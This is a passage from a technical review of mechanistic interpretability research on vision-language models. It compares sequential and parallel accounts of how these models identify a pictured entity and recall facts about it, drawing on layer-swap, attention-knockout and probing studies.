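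In the passed-layers version, which Venhoff and colleagues hold, the layers that recall facts come early, and the model has already passed them by the time it identifies what is in the picture. Their example is a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier with the question of which country it is in. When the question names the glacier, the early MLPs process the name and supply "Argentina". When the model has only the photograph to identify the glacier, the early MLPs process image tokens that do not yet represent it in a form they can use. The model recognises the glacier in the middle layers, after those MLPs have run.

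If recall starts at layer a, the passed-layers version requires

t < a

The model must identify the person early enough for its recall layers to use the result, however many layers it has in total. Suppose that recall takes place in layers 3 to 10 (again invented numbers). A model that identifies Williams at layer 20 cannot recall his profession, birthplace or spouse. Layer 17 would still be too late, but if the model identified him at layer 2, it could recall all three facts.

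The real division cannot be this sharp. When the models that Biran and colleagues tested succeeded, the second answer appeared in the middle and upper layers, so those layers can recall some facts. A more realistic claim is that early layers hold many facts that later layers lack.

Research on text-only models gives this claim some support. When Llama 3 70B failed, the bridge entity was readable by layer 29 on average, which left 51 layers, more than Llama 3 8B has in total. The larger model therefore seems unlikely to have run out of layers, unless recall also takes far more layers in a deeper model. However, the average covers only the 57% of failures in which the bridge entity was readable at all. In the others, the model may have identified it very late.

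In a small experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*) trained an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that used only 95% of them. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. It learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact came from the 95%, but stayed near chance when it came from the 5%, although it knew those facts individually. Both kinds of question require two steps in the same 8 layers, so a lack of depth cannot explain the difference.

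Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers had learned to recall single facts, while the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output. They then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. Each question still passed through 8 layers, but the upper half could now recall facts too. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed reached 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and 84% when both did. On facts from Wikidata, written as ordinary sentences, accuracy was 79% and 66%.

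Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Each model had the same number of layers in both cases, so how a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use that fact in a second step.

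For VLMs, the two versions lead to these predictions:

| | Too few layers left | Recall layers already passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper models | The gap narrows if more layers remain after identification and recall does not take more layers too. | Extra depth does not help unless identification comes before the recall layers. |
| Entities identified early | Every layer gained helps, so the gap narrows gradually. | The gap stays wide until identification comes before the recall layers, then closes quickly. |
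| Back-patching | It helps more when the vector goes through more layers again, whichever layers they are. | It helps only if the vector goes back to a point before the recall layers. |
| Writing the name out | The gap closes, because recall can start at the first layer when the model processes the written name. | The gap closes, because the written name goes through the early recall layers. |

With the invented numbers above, moving a vector from layer 20 to layer 12 would leave 20 layers, enough to recall the spouse if any layers can do the recall, but not if recall needs layers 3 to 10. Moving the vector to layer 2 should work on both versions. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best from upper source layers to lower target layers. This pattern does not favour either version, because such patches give the model both more layers and access to the early ones.

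A failed back-patch is also hard to interpret, because early layers may be unable to use a vector from a later one. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model, a bridge entity's vectors at layers 1 and 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. With shared weights, the similarity was 0.81. Back-patching could therefore fail in a VLM even if early layers hold the missing fact. Writing the name out avoids this problem, since the early layers then receive the name as ordinary text, but it can't distinguish the two versions because both predict that it will work.

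## The parallel account: identification and recall overlap across layers

In the parallel account, recall starts before identification is complete. Cohen and colleagues describe this as one of two explanations that would fit their patching results. The question positions draw on the image tokens before the middle layers, at the same time as identification, and the model gradually combines the two processes over several layers. Information that reaches the question positions later has more influence. Cohen and colleagues need this last condition to explain why replacing the image tokens halfway through LLaVA's layers still changes which entity it names, even though the question positions have already had many layers to read the original image.

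They offer this path only as a possibility. In their introduction they call identification and recall "deeply entangled", which fits the parallel account, but in their conclusion they favour the sequential one. Nobody appears to have defended the parallel account outright for VLMs. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the two steps happen in order. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that early-to-middle MLPs at the image tokens promote stored facts about the pictured entity, which hints at overlap, but they attribute their results to slow identification. Most of the case for the parallel account therefore comes from text-only models.

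### Recalling a fact before the name is settled

A model must identify a man exactly to recall whom he married, but it can recall his nationality from a much less precise identification. Suppose that, halfway through the backbone, a model has narrowed a photographed man to three actors, with weights of 0.5 for Robin Williams, 0.3 for Billy Crystal and 0.2 for Hugh Laurie. If it recalls facts about all three in proportion to these weights, "actor" gets a weight of 1, "American" gets 0.8, and no spouse gets more than 0.5. The profession and nationality are already usable, but the spouse depends on how later layers narrow the identification.

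Visible cues, such as a national team shirt that hints at a footballer's language, can work in a similar way. On the parallel account, they are an ordinary part of how a model reaches an answer.

Two examples from Cohen and colleagues suggest that a VLM can recognize roughly who someone is without being able to name them. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify a person while blocking attention from the question positions to the image tokens in every layer from the first up to a chosen one. When the block ended at layer 10, the model still named LeBron James. When it ended at layer 19, the model described a man with a basketball who "appears to be a basketball player", and at layer 20 it described only a man in a yellow shirt in front of a crowd. For Donald Trump, the model stopped giving the name once the block covered the first five layers, and described a public speaker or politician instead.

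These examples are weak evidence. The model named James again when the block reached layer 22, so the decline was not steady. The pictures also showed a basketball and apparently a microphone, so the model could have inferred the occupation from the scene rather than the face.

The parallel account also requires image information to reach the question positions early. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced this flow in four LLaVA models using attention knockout. General information about the whole image reaches the question positions in the lower layers. Information about the objects relevant to the question follows in the middle layers, and the combined information moves to the last position in the higher layers. These results support early transfer of image information, but the questions were about visible things,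 such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, so the results do not show that this transfer starts any factual recall.

A more direct test would use people whom the model cannot name. Most measurements of the gap exclude them and so cannot detect facts that a model recalls without a name. If the parallel account is right, a model should correctly answer questions about these people's profession or nationality more often than clothing and setting alone would allow.

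### Several candidates at once

Text-only models can carry several possible intermediate answers forward at once. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) tested four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 6,547 two-step prompts. Each prompt required a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital or calling code.

At each layer, the researchers decoded the model's internal state into scores for 117 countries. They fitted a linear regression from these scores to the last layer's scores for the possible answers. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86%. When a model gave several countries high scores, the matching answers tended to rank in the same order.

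This also worked for invented people, though less accurately. A regression fitted to real celebrities explained more than 30% of the variation on average in prompts with 100 made-up names. The models seem to have turned guesses about the person's country into guesses about the answer, even though there was no correct country. A VLM that has narrowed a face down to a few people might similarly turn those candidates into guesses about the answer.

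But "parallel" here means that the models follow several candidates at once. The two steps still happen largely in order, with the country scores rising first and then falling as the answer scores rise. The study is therefore stronger evidence that recall can begin before the identity is settled than that the two steps overlap across many layers. It is also correlational, as Shalev and colleagues acknowledge, and it uses a short list of countries, whereas a photograph could show any of thousands of people.

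Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes within a single pass to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One route goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The other route is a "shortcut" that does not depend on working out the state first. This is one case study, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

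LLaVA is less likely to have a shortcut of this kind for images. To link a face directly to the name of the person's spouse, a model would need training examples that pair the two, and LLaVA's small image datasets can hardly provide them. A model trained on trillions of multimodal tokens has had more opportunity to learn such links.

### Working on the question before the entity is known

A model can also make progress on the question during identification. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B and with a small handwritten set of facts. They measured how much each attention head and the MLPs directly added to the score of each possible next token.

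Some heads attended to the subject and raised the scores of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of which fact the prompt required. One sports head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country. Other heads attended to the relation ("is in the country of") and raised many countries, regardless of the subject. A third group did both, and the MLPs at the last position raised the whole category of possible answers. Most of these contributions could not select the right answer alone, but all of them raised "Italy", so it had the highest total score.

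A question about a photograph states the relation in text, so the model can compute the part of the sum that depends on the relation without identifying the subject. If the question asks for a country, the model can raise the scores of all countries early on, and a partial identification may then be enough to favour the right one. This should help most when the category is small, as with countries. Raising the scores of all people's names would hardly narrow down whom Robin Williams married. The pattern may be weaker in larger models, where preliminary results suggested that the relation heads depend more on the subject.

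*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured when the relation and the entity each begin to control the output. Agarwal copied the state at the last position from one prompt into another at every second layer. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. If the copied state comes from a prompt about the language of France and the model answers "French", the relation controls the output. If the state comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", the entity does. The table gives the first layer at which each kind of copying worked in more than 40% of cases at two tested layers in a row.

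| Model | Layers | Relation controls the output from | Entity controls the output from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first by 10 to 16 layers, and the order held at all four thresholds Agarwal tried, from 20% to 50%. The eight prompt types included plurals and past tenses as well as facts. All were short fill-in-the-blank sentences, and none had two steps.

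These results also weaken one argument for the sequential account. In Llama 3 8B, the entity controls the last position only from layer 20 of 32, even though the prompt names it in text. A similar delay with pictures therefore does not show that recall began late.

Text has an advantage at the entity's own token, however. In the early layers, copying the state at that token changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the last position changed it in about 2%. The early layers can therefore process "Japan" long before the result is used at the last position, and the information that reaches that position in later layers may already be "Tokyo". An important question for a VLM is whether the image tokens support the same early processing.

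### Recall without a fixed set of layers

Using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that recall in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B is less tied to one fixed block of early layers. If every fact came from such a block, overlap would help only to the extent that identification had begun by those layers.

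The first experiment froze the vectors at the entity's tokens after a given layer, so that all higher layers received the same state. The models could still give answers such as "German" when the freeze began, on average, after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. The second experiment tested which layers the entity's vectors could skip by filling the skipped layers with states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. About a third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

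For most facts, a second path through a different set of layers could also produce the same answer. Llama had such a path in 80.1% of cases, ending on average at layer 13.9, and Qwen had one in 82.7%, ending on average at layer 18.1. Deeper layers can therefore do some of the recall that usually happens early, which would give a model more chances to recall facts about an entity it identifies late. But Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models use these deeper paths without intervention. Each path also started from the input vectors of the written name, which a photograph does not supply.

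Recall may not require an explicit identity either. The researchers used Patchscopes, which Biran and colleagues had used to look for bridge entities, to test whether the entity's full name was readable along each path. It was readable in only 12.9% of the ordinary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. If recall can work without a state that spells out the name, "identify first, then recall" may be too simple a description. The evidence is limited because Patchscopes can miss information that is present, and a text-only model does not need to reconstruct a name it has just read. A VLM must still distinguish Robin Williams from other people before it can recall his spouse, whether or not its internal states contain his name in readable form.

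### Comparing the accounts with one formula

A simple formula puts the two accounts on the same scale:

recall signal = Σ w(l) · s(l)

The sum runs over all layers. s(l) is how far the model has identified the entity at layer l, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and w(l) is that layer's share of recall. When the question names the entity, s is roughly 1 from the start, so the signal is roughly the sum of the weights.

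Suppose a backbone has 32 layers, each with a weight of 1. On the sequential account, s jumps from 0 to 1 after layer 20, so only the last 12 layers contribute and the signal is 12 of 32. On the parallel account, suppose s rises linearly to 1 at layer 20, so that s(l) = l/20. The first 20 layers contribute (1 + 2 + … + 20)/20 = 10.5 and the last 12 contribute 12, for a total of 22.5 of 32.

If recall takes place only in layers 1 to 10, the sudden jump in identification comes too late, so the total signal available to recall is 0. With the gradual rise, the total is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/20 = 2.75 out of a possible 10.

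A third case reflects the idea that later information has more influence, by setting each layer's weight equal to its number.

| Where recall takes place | Entity named in text | Sequential account | Parallel account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 32 layers | 32 | 12 (38%) | 22.5 (70%) |
| Only in layers 1 to 10 | 10 | 0 (0%) | 2.75 (28%) |
| In all layers, with weight rising with depth | 528 | 318 (60%) | 461.5 (87%) |

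Both accounts predict worse answers from pictures than from names, but overlap always reduces the loss, so a wide gap is harder for the parallel account to explain. If a fact needs a signal of at least r, the case with a sudden jump and equal layers gives the earlier condition t + r ≤ L. The parallel account can explain all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's loss on PopVQA only if 39% of the facts the model can recall from names need a signal above 22.5. The sequential account requires the same share to need a signal above 12.

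The parallel account is more consistent with a large loss if recall happens mostly in early layers, as in the ordinary paths that Hochman and colleagues found. It fits less well if later information has more influence, as has been suggested, because the predicted loss of signal then falls to 13%. However, that suggestion came from experiments on naming entities, and the layers that matter most for naming may not be the ones that matter most for recalling facts.

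The straight line is only an illustration. Venhoff and colleagues trained linear probes to tell which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In three LLaVA models, accuracy stayed poor in the early layers and then rose sharply between the middle and late layers, which looks closer to a sudden jump than to a steady rise. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was high throughout. These probes tested object categories, however, not individual people. Even a gradual rise in average accuracy would not show that a model identifies each person gradually. If it identifies one person suddenly at layer 10 and another suddenly at layer 20, the average over many people rises smoothly.

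The value of s may also depend on the question. By layer 10, a model might have enough information to recall that a man is American but almost none that would help it recall his spouse. It would then fit the parallel account for nationality and the sequential account for spouse, so the two accounts are better understood as ends of a range.

### What each account predicts

Accuracy alone can hide whether a loss is graded or all-or-nothing, because it measures only whether the top answer is right. Accuracy across many facts also declines gradually under the sequential account, because some facts need more layers than others. The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer for a single fact is more informative.

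Earlier identification helps recall on both accounts, but less on the parallel account. If each layer can contribute equally to recall, identifying the entity one layer sooner adds a full layer's worth of recall on the sequential account. On the parallel account, it adds only half a layer's worth, because the model was already making partial use of the layers before identification.

Removing late layers should hurt answers from pictures more than answers from names, especially if the sequential account is right. The comparison with names is necessary because late layers also turn a recalled fact into output, so removing them hurts both kinds of answer. The numbers in the table cover only the effect on recall.

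| | Sequential account | Parallel account |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a single fact | All or nothing. The model recalls the fact if enough layers, or the right ones, remain. | Graded. The right answer loses support but may still come first. |
| Coarse facts (nationality) and fine facts (spouse) | Coarse facts survive better only if they need fewer layers or can use later ones. | Coarse facts survive better because a partial identification is enough for them. |
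| Identification complete at layer 15 instead of 20 | The signal rises from 12 to 17 of 32. If recall sits in layers 1 to 10, it stays at 0. | The signal rises from 22.5 to 25 of 32. If recall sits in layers 1 to 10, it rises from 2.75 to 3.7 of 10. |
| Last eight layers removed | The signal falls by 67%, from 12 to 4, compared with 25% for a named entity. If recall sits in layers 1 to 10, nothing changes. | The signal falls by 36%, from 22.5 to 14.5, compared with 25% for a named entity. If recall sits in layers 1 to 10, nothing changes. |

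## At which layer the image determines the identified entity

Cohen and colleagues used three interventions to find out at which layer the image determines the entity a VLM names. They replaced the image tokens with those of another image, stopped the backbone from updating the image tokens, and blocked attention from the question positions to the image tokens. They ran the first two experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B and both versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B, and the third on LLaVA-1.5-7B alone. All three models have 32 layers, and the experiments used only entities that the model named correctly without intervention.

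Every prompt asked for the entity's name, as in "Identify by name the subject in this image." The results therefore concern when models identify an entity, and none of the experiments measured factual recall.

### Replacing the image tokens at one layer

The first experiment uses pictures of two entities, such as the Spotify logo and the basketball player LeBron James:

1. The model processes the picture of the logo, and the researchers store its image tokens at every layer.
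2. The model processes the picture of James. At one chosen layer, the researchers replace all the image tokens with the stored ones from the same layer.
3. The model runs the remaining layers and names an entity.

Image tokens cannot attend to the question, so after the swap they develop just as they did for the logo. The question tokens therefore attend to the picture of James below the chosen layer and to the logo from that layer on. The model names Spotify after an early swap and James after a late one, and the critical layer is where its answer changes.

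The critical layer was 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP, 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 24 in LLaVA-MORE with CLIP. The switch was abrupt in LLaVA-1.5-7B but gradual in LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, where layer 24 is the middle of a transition. When the swap came after layer 25, all three models reliably named the original entity.

The two versions of LLaVA-MORE have the same backbone, so the seven-layer difference between their critical layers comes from the encoder. Other factors also affect the critical layer, since LLaVA-1.5-7B uses CLIP too but has an earlier critical layer than LLaVA-MORE with CLIP.

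Cohen and colleagues also swapped entities of different types in LLaVA-1.5-7B, such as a person and a logo. For these swaps, they replaced words like "painting" or "place" in the prompt with "subject" so that the wording would not favour one type. When the swap came at layer 14 or earlier, the model named the new entity every time, even though the preceding layers had processed the original image.

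The critical layer shows when the question positions have received the image information needed to name the entity. They may have had this information earlier, since the model could have identified James by layer 12 and then overwritten the result when information from the logo arrived. Identification could also finish after the critical layer, if the question positions receive only visual features and the name still has to be computed from them. The 12 layers that remain in LLaVA-1.5-7B are therefore only a rough estimate of how many are left for recall.

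### Freezing the image tokens

A late critical layer could mean that the image tokens do not contain the entity's identity until that layer, or that they contain it much earlier but the question positions do not use it until then. To find out which, Cohen and colleagues copied the image tokens from a chosen layer into every later layer up to about layer 20, so that the backbone could not process them further across those layers. The question positions could still attend to the image tokens, but the image token vectors were the same at each of these layers.

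When the freeze began at layer 0, the question positions could get image information only from the projector's output. LLaVA-MORE still named almost 50% of the entities with SigLIP and over 30% with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed 4 to 10 more layers of image processing to reach the same results as these two versions, and matched them when the freeze began at layer 13.

For almost half of its entities, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP receives image tokens that already contain enough information to identify the entity. Yet replacing these tokens can still change the name the model gives until layer 17. A usable representation can therefore form many layers before the model transfers it to the question positions. Separating these two events let Cohen and colleagues compare a model's factual accuracy on entities it can identify early with its accuracy on the rest.

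The frozen image tokens may not contain anything like a name. The question positions continue to process the information they receive from the image tokens, and much of the conversion from a face to "LeBron James" may happen there. The experiment shows only that the image tokens themselves needed no further processing.

The result for LLaVA-MORE is also less clear with CLIP than with SigLIP. With CLIP, the critical layer is 24 but the freeze ends at about layer 20, so the backbone has a few layers to process the image tokens before the question positions stop depending on them. With SigLIP, the freeze covers every layer up to the critical layer.

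Failures under freezing are harder to interpret than successes, because attention at layer 15 normally reads image tokens that have passed through 14 layers and may be unable to read the same information in its layer 0 form. The figures of 50% and 30% are therefore better treated as lower bounds on the share of entities identifiable from the projector's output.

In *Just MLPs*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this difference in form matters. They kept the backbone's weights fixed and trained small modules that calculate each layer's image tokens directly from the projector's output, so that these tokens skip the backbone's own attention and MLPs. Across nine benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 61.9 with the modules and 65.6 without them, and Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 74.4 with them and 80.1 without. Most of the information these models need thus seems to be present before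 the first layer, and usable if each layer receives it in a suitable form. However, the trained modules may do some of the recognition themselves, and the benchmarks consist mostly of general visual questions, not questions about the names of people and places.

### Blocking attention from either end

In the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues used attention knockout to prevent the question positions in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to the image tokens. They blocked this attention either from a chosen layer through the last, or from the first layer through a chosen one.

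Blocking the last third of the layers had little effect on naming, but blocking the second half or more made it collapse. The sharp change came between layers 15 and 20, which fits the critical layer of 20 found in the swaps. When blocking started at the first layer and extended upwards, naming declined gradually, with larger losses around the middle layers, where it also collapsed. The model could still name most entities with many of the early layers blocked.

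In one experiment, the early layers processed the wrong picture and the model still named the new entity every time, but in the other, those layers had no access to any picture and the model began to fail to name some entities. This suggests that the early layers use some general information from the image but do not need the right entity. They might, for example, prepare the question positions to locate a subject in the picture. The difference could also be a side effect of the method. Attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking several hundred image tokens shifts all their weight to the remaining positions, which may disturb the model more than a different picture does.

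### Why the results fit both accounts

On the sequential account, the question positions receive the entity's identity from the image at around layer 20, and recall begins after that. On the parallel account, recall could start from a rough identification at layer 5, while the exact name still depends on information those positions receive at layer 18. All three interventions would give the same results under either account, because the only output was a name.

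The image might also determine the entity at an earlier or later layer when the model is asked a factual question. The prompt "Identify by name the subject in this image" mentions no relation, such as "spouse", so the model has no particular fact to retrieve.

The critical layers also do not match the accuracy gaps on PopVQA. LLaVA-MORE has 15 layers left after its critical layer with SigLIP and only 8 with CLIP, so if the gap depended only on the number of remaining layers, it would be wider with CLIP. It is slightly narrower, at 16.3 points compared with 17.6 with SigLIP. This is only weak evidence against the sequential account, because the two versions recognise different entities and their critical layers were measured only on naming.

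The same swap would be more informative with a factual question. Suppose researchers ask "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?" and replace Robin Williams's image tokens with Billy Crystal's at layer 14. If the model has begun recalling facts by then, the name of one of Williams's wives should be more probable than it would be with an unrelated first picture. Otherwise, Williams's marriages should not affect the answer.

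### Other studies of image-to-text information flow

Several other studies blocked attention in LLaVA and similar models, but with different tasks:

- Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked models to describe 80 photographs. They blocked attention to the image from a chosen layer onwards, and GPT-4 compared the objects mentioned before and after.
- Zhang and colleagues, in their work on LLaVA models, asked about visible properties and positions of objects. They blocked attention from the question to the image in windows of nine layers and measured the fall in the probability of the right answer.
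- Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 photographs. They blocked several connections between groups of tokens. The table below gives the result for preventing the last position from attending to the object's image tokens.

| Study | Model | Layers | Task | Layers where blocking mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Naming entities | 15–20 |
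| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Describing pictures | 4–20 |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | 80 | Describing pictures | 20–40 |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Naming objects | 15–24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | Properties and positions of objects | 0–4, then around 10 |

The results of Zhang and colleagues differ most from the others. Blocking the first few layers lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average, and blocking layers around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% in four of the six question types. The right answer then became readable at the last position around the middle of the model. The task may explain why this happened so early, since many of the questions listed the possible answers, such as wood or metal, and telling wood from metal takes less visual detail than telling one actor from another.

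Their method also measures something slightly different, because the model can still read the image in the remaining layers when nine are blocked from doing so. A large loss therefore means that later layers could not make up for what the model missed, while a small loss may mean only that they did make up for it.

Kaduri and colleagues found that InternVL2-76B described pictures almost as well as usual when it could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of its depth. In another test, they had the model read the prompt "describe the image", kept the internal states of the prompt's tokens, removed the image tokens and asked yes/no questions about the picture. For questions about celebrities, accuracy was 70%, compared with 83% when the model had the full picture and 50% for random guessing. The prompt's tokens therefore carry some information about who is in a picture even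 when the prompt doesn't ask for a name. On the parallel account, this information could support early recall, but the experiment does not show at which layer it arrived.

### When the image tokens become readable as words

Another way to find the layer where identification happens is to decode the image tokens into words with the logit lens. Neo and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs of large objects. The image tokens over an object matched its name most often at layer 25.7 on average, where only 23.7% of them did. In Qwen2-VL-2B, matches peaked at layer 25.1 of 29, at 6.5% of the tokens.

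Other studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B report similar results. According to *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), decoding the image tokens gives essentially random guesses about object categories up to the middle layers, and exact categories emerge only later. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found strong attention to the image from layers 5 to 26, but the decoded words matched the image only from layer 19.

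These measurements would place identification at a later layer than the swaps do. By layer 25, replacing the image tokens no longer changes which entity LLaVA-1.5-7B names, so the information must have reached the question positions before the image tokens were most readable. The transfer evidently does not require readable words in the image tokens. The comparison is indirect because the decoding experiments used everyday objects, but the logit lens also detected information at later layers than other methods did in GLM-5.2.

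In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used a statistical measure instead of decoded words. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they estimated how much information about the answer was available only from the image tokens and how much only from the question tokens. The image-only information was highest at layers 0 and 1, and the question-only information rose sharply from about layer 19, close to the critical layer of 20.

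This agreement is less informative than it looks. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question's tokens to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, the information found only in the question's tokens still rose in the late layers. For some types of question, it ended up higher than without the block. The late rise therefore cannot be a reliable sign that image information has arrived.

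### Layer-by-layer studies of newer models

Lei and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, with LLaVA-1.5-7B by blocking attention from text to image in groups of layers. The table shows percentage accuracy on RealWorldQA and MMStar, two benchmarks of general visual questions. The middle group covers layers 13 to 22 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 11 to 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Layers blocked | Qwen3-VL-4B, RealWorldQA | Qwen3-VL-4B, MMStar | LLaVA-1.5-7B, RealWorldQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMStar |
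|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 64.9 | 54.9 | 37.0 |
| First 10 | 72.9 | 62.8 | 49.4 | 31.0 |
| Middle 10 | 45.9 | 40.5 | 48.1 | 36.3 |
| Last 10 | 71.1 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 36.4 |
| All | 46.1 | 25.6 | 42.4 | 24.9 |

Qwen3-VL-4B depends heavily on its middle layers. On RealWorldQA, blocking them hurt performance as much as blocking all 36 layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B is less consistent, since its first ten layers mattered more than its middle ten on MMStar. The layers that matter most for one task are therefore not a reliable indication of which matter most for another, even in the same model.

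Attention weights show a similar pattern in the Qwen3-VL family. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that while generating their reasoning, the 4B, 8B and 32B models attend to the image mainly in intermediate layers and only weakly in early and late ones. If the same is true for factual questions, better training has not removed the delay before a model uses the image.

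In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) tried to make models mention objects that were not in the picture. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for pictures with and without an object, such as a cat, and added this difference to the model's internal state at one layer during another run. In Gemma 3, this worked best in two groups of layers, one in the middle and one near the end. The method finds the layers where adding a concept most effectively changes the output, which are not necessarily the layers where the model recognises the object.

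The closest counterpart to the swaps of Cohen and colleagues comes from Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and used pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. At each layer they replaced either the image tokens, the question's tokens or the last position with states from the other picture's run. They scored the effect as

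restoration = (P_swap − P_orig) / (P_other − P_orig)

where each P is the probability of the other picture's answer: after the swap, in the original run and in the other picture's own run. A score of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it fully transferred the answer.

When the model had to name an object, replacing the image tokens changed the answer through most of the network, while replacing the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. The object's identity therefore passes directly from the image tokens to the last position, in the later layers. For questions about spatial relations, the information moved from the image to the question's tokens in the intermediate layers, and after that the image tokens no longer affected the answer. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object names also passed partly through the question's tokens.

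Salazar and colleagues also found that blocking attention, or knockout, can miss a route that the model normally uses. Preventing the last position from attending to the image barely changed accuracy in naming objects, although the swaps showed that the model normally relies on this route. The question's tokens contain a spare copy of the information, which the model uses when this route is blocked. This is less of a concern for the late layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, because the swaps and the knockouts of Cohen and colleagues both indicate that the image stops mattering at about layer 20.

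The route matters for recall because it determines where the model can add stored facts. In text-only models, the MLPs add facts about the subject at the subject's own tokens. If a VLM sends a person's identity straight to the last position, recall has to happen there, in the remaining layers. If the identity first reaches a word such as "subject" in the question, the MLPs at that word could start adding facts before the model uses them at the last position. A factual question requires the model to combine the image with a relation in the text, so it may be closer to the spatial questions than to simple naming, but Salazar and colleagues did not test factual questions.

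## Whether earlier identification gives better factual answers

If VLMs fail factual questions because they identify the entity too late, they should lose less accuracy on entities they identify early. Cohen and colleagues tested this with their freezing experiment, in which the backbone stops updating the image tokens until about layer 20. They counted an entity as early if the model could still name it when the freeze began before layer 5, and as late if it needed more processing. The test covers only the two versions of LLaVA-MORE, because LLaVA-1.5-7B usually identifies entities late by this measure.

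### Early and late entities compared

| LLaVA-MORE-8B with | Entities | Accuracy from name | Accuracy from picture | Drop (points) | Drop as share of accuracy from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The models answered more questions correctly about entities they identified early, whether they were given names or pictures. Accuracy also fell by more percentage points from names to pictures for these entities, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that the models do not benefit from having the identity early. But as a proportion of the accuracy from names, the drop was smaller for these entities than for those identified later.

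The two measures disagree because the models know more facts about early entities and so have more to lose. If K is the accuracy from the name and p is the share of it that survives with a picture, then

gap = K · (1 − p)

A higher K widens the gap even if p stays the same. If early entities lost the same share as late ones, their drop would be nearly 20 points with CLIP and 21 with SigLIP. The actual drops are 18.2 and 18.3 points.

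The relative drop suits the sequential account better because that account concerns facts the model knows but cannot reach from the picture. But the change in the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) is also a reasonable measure, and it gives a less clear result. With CLIP, replacing the name with a picture divides these odds by 2.25 for early entities and 2.24 for late ones, which is practically a tie. With SigLIP, it divides them by 2.34 for early entities and 2.53 for late ones, a small advantage for early entities.

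The differences may also be due to chance. The overall averages imply that about a third of the 844 entities are identified early with CLIP, and about half of the 660 with SigLIP. For groups of this size, the paper's significance tests suggest a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points for the difference between the early and late drops. The observed differences are 2.8 points with CLIP and 1.3 with SigLIP. The differences in the relative drops are similarly uncertain.

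Even the relative drops show a much smaller benefit than the sequential account would predict if these entities were identified by layer 5. The model would then have about 27 layers left for recall, compared with 15 after the critical layer with SigLIP and 8 with CLIP. If depth is the limit, that many extra layers should remove much of the loss, but the loss falls only from 50% to 44% and from 44% to 41%.

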